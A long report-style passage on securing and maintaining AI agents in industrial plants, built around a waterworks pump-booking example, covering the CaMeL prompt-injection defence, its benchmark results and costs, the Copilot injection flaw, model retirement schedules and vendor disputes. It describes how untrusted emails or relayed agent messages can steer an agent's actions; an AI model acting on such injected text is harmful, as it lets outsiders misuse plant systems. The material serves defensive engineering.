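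A dishonest supplier could still propose the worst hour that the policy allows. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes the same weakness in plans fixed in advance, where outside text cannot add an action but can change the information that a planned action uses. Here CaMeL depends on limits that someone has to choose, like those in Google's cooling system. A limit on working hours, for example, would not help if the town uses the most water at 10 a.m.

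### What someone must write for the old scheduling system

CaMeL does not require changes inside the scheduling system, but someone must write at least two tools to access that system, perhaps in an MCP server. One tool would check whether a pump can stop, and the other would book the shutdown. A tool that cancels bookings would also be useful, but it would need its own policy.

The tools' outputs also need exact documentation. An ordinary agent can read an output and work out what it means, but CaMeL's planning model has to write the code that handles the output before seeing it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a description of the output format to every tool they tested. They considered this a modest, one-time job for the owner. It may take longer for a system whose manual is lost, because somebody will have to find out whether it writes the day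 before the month and what it returns when a pump number does not exist.

The owner must also decide which information to trust. If contractors can type in the comment field of a scheduling record, that field needs the same treatment as an email, even if the record looks internal. The pump number in the same record may need a different label.

Policies take the most ongoing work. CaMeL has a policy for each tool, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) warns that organisations with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Even a small waterworks has to update its rules. If it hires a second maintenance crew and starts servicing two pumps at once, the rule about one pump per station will reject valid bookings until someone changes it. Staff whose valid requests are often refused will probably ask for a way around the policy.

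An agent can operate old systems that have only a screen interface by looking at the screen and clicking. CaMeL is poorly suited to this because its planning model has to foresee every window and message that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to such agents and kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. The planning model's programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 when the agent had ordinary tools.

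It is also hard to write a policy for clicks, because clicking the same position may book a shutdown on one screen and delete one on the next. Foerster and colleagues left such policies out for this reason. An owner who can get a programmer to build two proper tools for the scheduling system should do that first, since they allow simple plans and meaningful rules.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

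Researchers usually measure these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 realistic tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel booking, and originally had 629 security tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The GPT-4o row comes from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results and so took them from earlier published work. The other rows come from *AttriGuard*.

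| Model | No attack, without CaMeL | No attack, with CaMeL | Under attack, without CaMeL | Under attack, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0 | 53.6 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 37.0 | 47.7 | 39.3 |

None of the attacks succeeded against CaMeL in these tests. Without attacks, it completed about a third fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Under attack, the difference nearly disappeared for two of the three models, because attacks also keep an unprotected agent from completing its tasks. CaMeL therefore reduces task completion most for agents that are almost never attacked, which probably includes most maintenance agents.

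CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent passed work to four specialised ones. Giving each agent its own CaMeL instance reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models probably write plans that cover more of what can happen. The tests included no security policies, which would block some additional tasks in a real system.

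The strongest models also gain less from CaMeL, at least in tests. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. For the older GPT-4.1, CaMeL cut the success rate from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent. An owner with the newer model might reasonably question giving up 13 points for no measured benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues answered that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak, since a large public competition had found successful attacks against every leading model it included.

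The choice depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the waterworks makes 1,000 bookings a year and CaMeL fails on 134 that the agent would otherwise have completed. If an engineer needs ten minutes for each, that is about 22 hours of work a year. This is well worth the time if a false booking could cut off a hospital's water, but hard to justify for an agent that only drafts replies for someone to read.

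### Added time and tokens

Some defences also make the agent slower. *AttriGuard* reports average times for AgentDojo tasks under one kind of attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the unprotected agent took 11 seconds and CaMeL took 165. With Llama 3.3 70B, the times were 14 and 105 seconds. Three defences that made extra calls to a language model took 17 to 26 seconds with Gemini. The small filters added no time because they shortened the text the model had to read.

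According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL takes time because the planning model has to write a whole program, which is usually longer than an ordinary tool call. Running the program, rewriting it if there is an error, and calling the reading model for each piece of untrusted text add more time.

Estimates of CaMeL's extra token use vary widely. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. In the *AttriGuard* tests with Gemini, it used almost 11 times as many input tokens and 28 times as many output tokens. That comparison covered only tasks under attack, so its figures may be higher than usual.

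Even the bad case is affordable for a task like the pump booking. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the *AttriGuard* figures imply a cost of about 1.6 cents per task without CaMeL and 24 cents with it. Fifty tasks a day would cost $12 instead of 80 cents. Paying people to write and maintain the policies will probably cost far more.

A delay of nearly three minutes is no problem when a shutdown is days away. It will annoy an engineer waiting at a screen for an answer, and it may make an agent useless for advising operators during an alarm. Tallam and Miller suggested saving plans for common requests and using ordinary software instead of the reading model for text with a regular format. They reported that this cut time and tokens by up to half, but only in internal tests that they did not describe.

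### Tasks that do not fit a fixed plan

Some tasks can't be fully planned until the agent has read the email. Suppose the supplier replies that it can service pump 4 on Tuesday, but only if the waterworks first sends last month's vibration readings. An ordinary agent could find and send the readings, but CaMeL could do so only if the planning model's original plan provided for such a condition, because the request comes from untrusted text.

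This restriction is what protects the agent, so better programming cannot remove it entirely. A request for vibration readings and an attempt to steal data may look the same to the software. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most cannot handle tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. With CaMeL, the engineer can read the supplier's reply and then ask the agent to send the readings. This gives the agent a trusted instruction, but the engineer has to do part of the work the agent was meant to take over.

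A fixed plan can also continue when it should stop. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw cases in which an agent could not get data for the requested machine or dates, received data for similar ones, and carried on. The same could happen if the scheduling system has no entry for Tuesday and returns Wednesday's. The program would then book pump 4 using the wrong day's information, even with no attacker involved. A policy that compares the date in the answer with the date in the question would prevent this, but only if someone anticipates the error and writes the policy.

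According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, other researchers found that CaMeL's interpreter can label a value as trusted even though untrusted text influenced it indirectly. Programmers can improve the interpreter, but until they do, a policy that relies on those labels may sometimes allow an action it should refuse.

Agents that are protected individually may still be unsafe together. Suppose the waterworks has one agent for email and another for scheduling, each with its own CaMeL. If the email agent copies the supplier's words into a request to the scheduling agent, the scheduling agent treats them as instructions from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by sending instructions and outside data between agents separately. In their tests, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded on average without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own, and none with the separate channels.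 Both agents have to support the separate channels, just as the reservoir sensor and its display both have to support signing.

### A plan that a programmer writes once

A task that hardly changes does not need all of CaMeL. The steps for booking a pump shutdown are the same every time, so a programmer could write them once and do without the planning model. A language model would still read the supplier's email and return a time and a duration, and ordinary software would check both against the limits and send the booking. This keeps most of the protection, needs only one model call per email, and produces a program that engineers can test thoroughly before they use it.

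The agent that already runs at the waterworks would lose its direct access to the booking tool. It could still answer questions and draft emails, but bookings based on outside text would go through the new program. This follows David C's recommendation that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. A supplier may propose a shutdown time but not book it, so an agent that has just read the supplier's email should also only be able to propose one.

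An engineer can then confirm the proposal. The confirmation screen should show the pump, the time and the source of each, but not the agent's explanation, which the email might have influenced. With only five shutdowns a week, the engineer has time to check each one properly.

This approach becomes less attractive as the variety of tasks grows, because a programmer can write plans for the ten most common jobs but not for everything an engineer might ask. For the rest, the owner can use CaMeL, accept the risk of an ordinary agent with a well-trained model, or leave the work to people. The tools and limits written for the ten common jobs remain useful in each case because they restrict what reaches the scheduling system, whichever model sends the request.

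## Dependence on the vendor to repair or replace an AI model

Owners who use a commercial AI model usually cannot repair it themselves, so they depend on its vendor. This can work well. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, without customers having to do anything. But a vendor can also retire a model that an owner still needs, or break every customer's system at once with a faulty update.

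### How Microsoft repaired Copilot

The Copilot flaw allowed a form of prompt injection that gave an outsider access to confidential emails and files, even if the user made no mistake. The security company Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and told Microsoft (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft first tried to fix it in April, then found further problems in May. Windows Central reported that Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5 (GCVE, 2025, *CVE-2025-32711*). Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

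Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss thought the repair took unusually long, partly because Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain the new kind of flaw to them. But once Microsoft had a working fix, it could protect all its customers at once. Most of Abbott's pacemaker patients, by contrast, still lacked their update more than two years after its release.

Microsoft could do this because it owned and operated Copilot, and all its customers used one central service that they could reach only through a connection to Microsoft. By contrast, a vendor has no connection to an AI model inside an isolated plant, each plant has its own copy, and the owner decides when the process can stop for an update. Someone has to bring in the new version, test it and install it at every site. Even if a medical device has an Internet connection, its manufacturer may need FDA approval before making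 a repair that changes how the model performs.

A vendor that can repair its service centrally may still choose not to. In June 2025 researchers told 28 providers of language models about a flaw that could reveal the topic of an encrypted conversation. *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI and Microsoft had fixed the flaw by November, while other providers had declined to fix it and several had not replied. Customers could not install their own fix on those providers' servers.

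Customers also cannot easily check a repair made on someone else's servers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the change logs for Copilot's defences among the records that investigators would need to judge Microsoft's patches and measure the remaining risk. Some risk probably remained, since Gruss thought a lasting solution would require a new design.

### Sixty days' notice for a plant that runs for decades

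Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests to the model fail after the retirement date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but preview models may get only two weeks.

Customers who use a model through a cloud company may have to follow that company's retirement dates instead of the developer's. AWS's *Model lifecycle* provides for six months' notice before retirement for most models and 45 days for the rest. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* provides for 14 days' notice.

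These periods are very short for industry, where production machines commonly run for 10 to 15 years or longer. Suppose the waterworks installs an agent that is meant to last 20 years. The agent starts with a new model and switches to another new one whenever the old one is shut down. The table shows how many times the agent would change models if every model lasted as long as the one named, counting from that model's version date.

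| Model | Time until shutdown | Model changes in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 months | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 16 months | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21 months | 11 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 40 months | 5 |

If each model had the same 14-month lifespan as Sonnet 4.5, the waterworks would use 18 models over 240 months and change models 17 times. Vendors may keep models longer once progress slows, but their current commitments give little reason to expect this. Anthropic promises to keep its newest models available for only about a year after release.

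Even published notice periods are not entirely reliable. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o three months later, on 14 January 2027. A user on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained that this was shorter than the required notice. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it is unclear whether either applied here.

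A notice period may also miss the only time a plant can make a change. If the waterworks updates its software only during one short maintenance stop each year, a 60-day notice period has about a one in six chance of including that stop, and a six-month period has about a one in two chance. For a medical device that needs a new application, FDA's 90-day target for reviewing the most common type is already longer than Anthropic's minimum notice.

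Once AWS has scheduled a model for retirement, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. A waterworks that keeps an agent only for floods could therefore find out during a flood, weeks before the model's official end date, that the agent no longer works.

### Why every change means testing again

A replacement model may be better on average but still make mistakes that the old one did not. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching.

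Rare errors require many tests. Suppose the new model chooses the wrong pump once in every 1,000 requests. If the waterworks tests it on 300 requests, the chance of finding no error is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74 per cent. It would need about 3,000 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At the 24 cents per task estimated earlier for an agent with CaMeL, the computing for 3,000 tests would cost $720. Most of the expense is in writing the requests and correct answers, and in building a copy of the scheduling system so that the tests don't book real shutdowns.

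The waterworks can reuse this material for the next 16 changes if it keeps the material somewhere that will last. OpenAI scheduled its platform for running such tests to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on it had to move their tests as well as their agents.

The surrounding software may need changes too. In October 2026 Anthropic removed three settings from the latest version of its programming interface, including "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Software that still sends these settings to that version gets an error. An engineer who used a low temperature to make the agent's answers more consistent would have to rewrite its instructions for that purpose instead, then test the result.

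Retiring old models has a security benefit, because it forces owners to give up models that are easier to mislead. In the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, attacks often succeeded against the older GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Otherwise, many owners would probably keep an old model for as long as it seemed to work.

### The removal of Claude from US defence systems

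A customer can also lose a model because of a dispute with the vendor. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

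Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic agree by 27 February to a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which made 2 September the deadline.

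Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused because he was concerned that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. According to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the company argued in court that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing. The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. It also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should decide how Claude could be used.

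Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the case went to two courts because the department had made two designations under different laws. In California, a judge temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude but blocked wider measures, such as telling military contractors not to do unrelated business with Anthropic, as Popular AI (2026) explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

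The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The September ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

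The two courts disagreed about how real the danger was. The fear was that a vendor able to change a model to fix a flaw, as in the Copilot repair, could also change it in ways the customer does not want. At a hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor were enough to justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

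The case provides some evidence, but limited, of how hard it is to replace a model. In April, after the designation, the military was still using Claude in the conflict with Iran, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Huamani's report that the Pentagon could "continue to remove" Claude appeared three weeks after the 180 days had run out. The removal may therefore have been late, or the phrase may describe only what the ruling allowed.

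The 180-day limit does not show how long the work took, but one of the world's richest customers allowed itself three times Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days. A hospital or water company with a few software staff cannot safely assume that it could replace a model in 60 days unless it has tried. MeriTalk reported that the order also barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. A company that sells to the military could therefore have to replace a model because of a dispute in which it had no part.

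### When a fast repair causes the failure

When a vendor updates its customers' systems centrally, a faulty update can spread as quickly as a repair. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Windows security software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, and airlines, hospitals and banks had to interrupt their work. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

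CrowdStrike traced the crashes to a mismatch in the number of data fields, which its tests had missed. It had also sent the update to its customers without a gradual rollout. If it had started with 1 per cent of the computers and waited an hour, the same mistake would have crashed about 85,000.

A series of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether AI is making such failures more common. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported on the causes that officials and companies gave.

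| Date in November | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft | A defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 | NSA | Maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to security patches |

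Updates or patches therefore had a stated role in three of the five. Only the NSA outage has a reported link to AI, and it is indirect. AI had helped find serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, which led to urgent calls for updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not come back up as expected after the patching. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account but does not confirm it.

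Many people suspected a common cause or an attack. The government said there was no indication of either, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Raj Rajarajan, a security researcher at City St George's, University of London, expected more such incidents as AI spreads, because much of today's infrastructure was not built for AI's computing demands. None of the stated causes directly supports this forecast.

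There is better evidence that owners now have less time to install patches. Google reported that attackers were using language models to work out which weaknesses newly released patches repair. Owners who wait may therefore be in more danger after a patch comes out than before. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, said that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

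How long to wait before installing a patch depends on how easily an attacker can reach the system. For a public website, even a week may be too long. An isolated plant can usually let others install the patch first, which would expose an error like CrowdStrike's within minutes. Waiting would not have helped much with Microsoft's defect, which stayed hidden for months. Owners therefore also need a way to undo an update and to keep working while a system is down.

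### Ways to depend less on one vendor

An owner can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it on its own computers. Nobody can then retire or change the model without the owner's consent, and it works without an Internet connection. This makes it the most natural choice for an isolated plant.

But the owner also takes over the vendor's work. If researchers find a flaw like the one in Copilot, somebody at the plant has to hear about it, find or train a better version, test it and install it. A waterworks that kept one model for 20 years would avoid all the forced changes, but would end up with another legacy system. Replacing the model every four years, during planned maintenance stops, would mean four changes in 20 years, although a serious flaw might still force an extra one. The waterworks would also need suitable hardware and people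 who understand it, which small owners often lack.

Owners who prefer a hosted model can try to get longer support by contract. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and a model's provider. A plant could also ask for a minimum period of support, or for the right to run the model itself if the vendor stops offering it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the parameters of its retired models and hopes to make past models available again, but a plant cannot rely on that happening.

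A support contract is worth little if the vendor goes bankrupt. One owner in CISA's study had to remove an entire system after that happened. Large customers will also get better terms than small ones. A guarantee that a model will stay available doesn't mean the vendor can make it resist new attacks, so owners should ask for security repairs and notice of changes as well as continued access. Even then, the parties may disagree about what the contract permits, which is how the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began.

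The owner can also make models easier to replace. MCP lets different models use the same tools, and a small program between the agent and the model can translate requests into each vendor's format. The owner should keep its instructions and test cases for the model in its own files. OpenAI advised customers to move their stored prompts into their own software before it shut down the service that held them. Customers who had kept their prompts there from the start did not have to move them.

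A common interface may let an engineer connect a different model in an afternoon, but it does not make the new model behave like the old one, so the owner still has to test it. An owner who wants a second vendor's model ready at all times has to test both vendors' models. If each vendor's models lasted 14 months, the owner would need about 34 rounds of testing after model changes in 20 years, instead of 17 with one vendor.

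That is probably worthwhile for a hospital group or an army that cannot do without the agent for even a few days. The waterworks has a cheaper alternative. It books only five pump shutdowns a week, so its engineers can book them by hand until a new model has passed the tests, as long as someone still knows how to use the old scheduling system.
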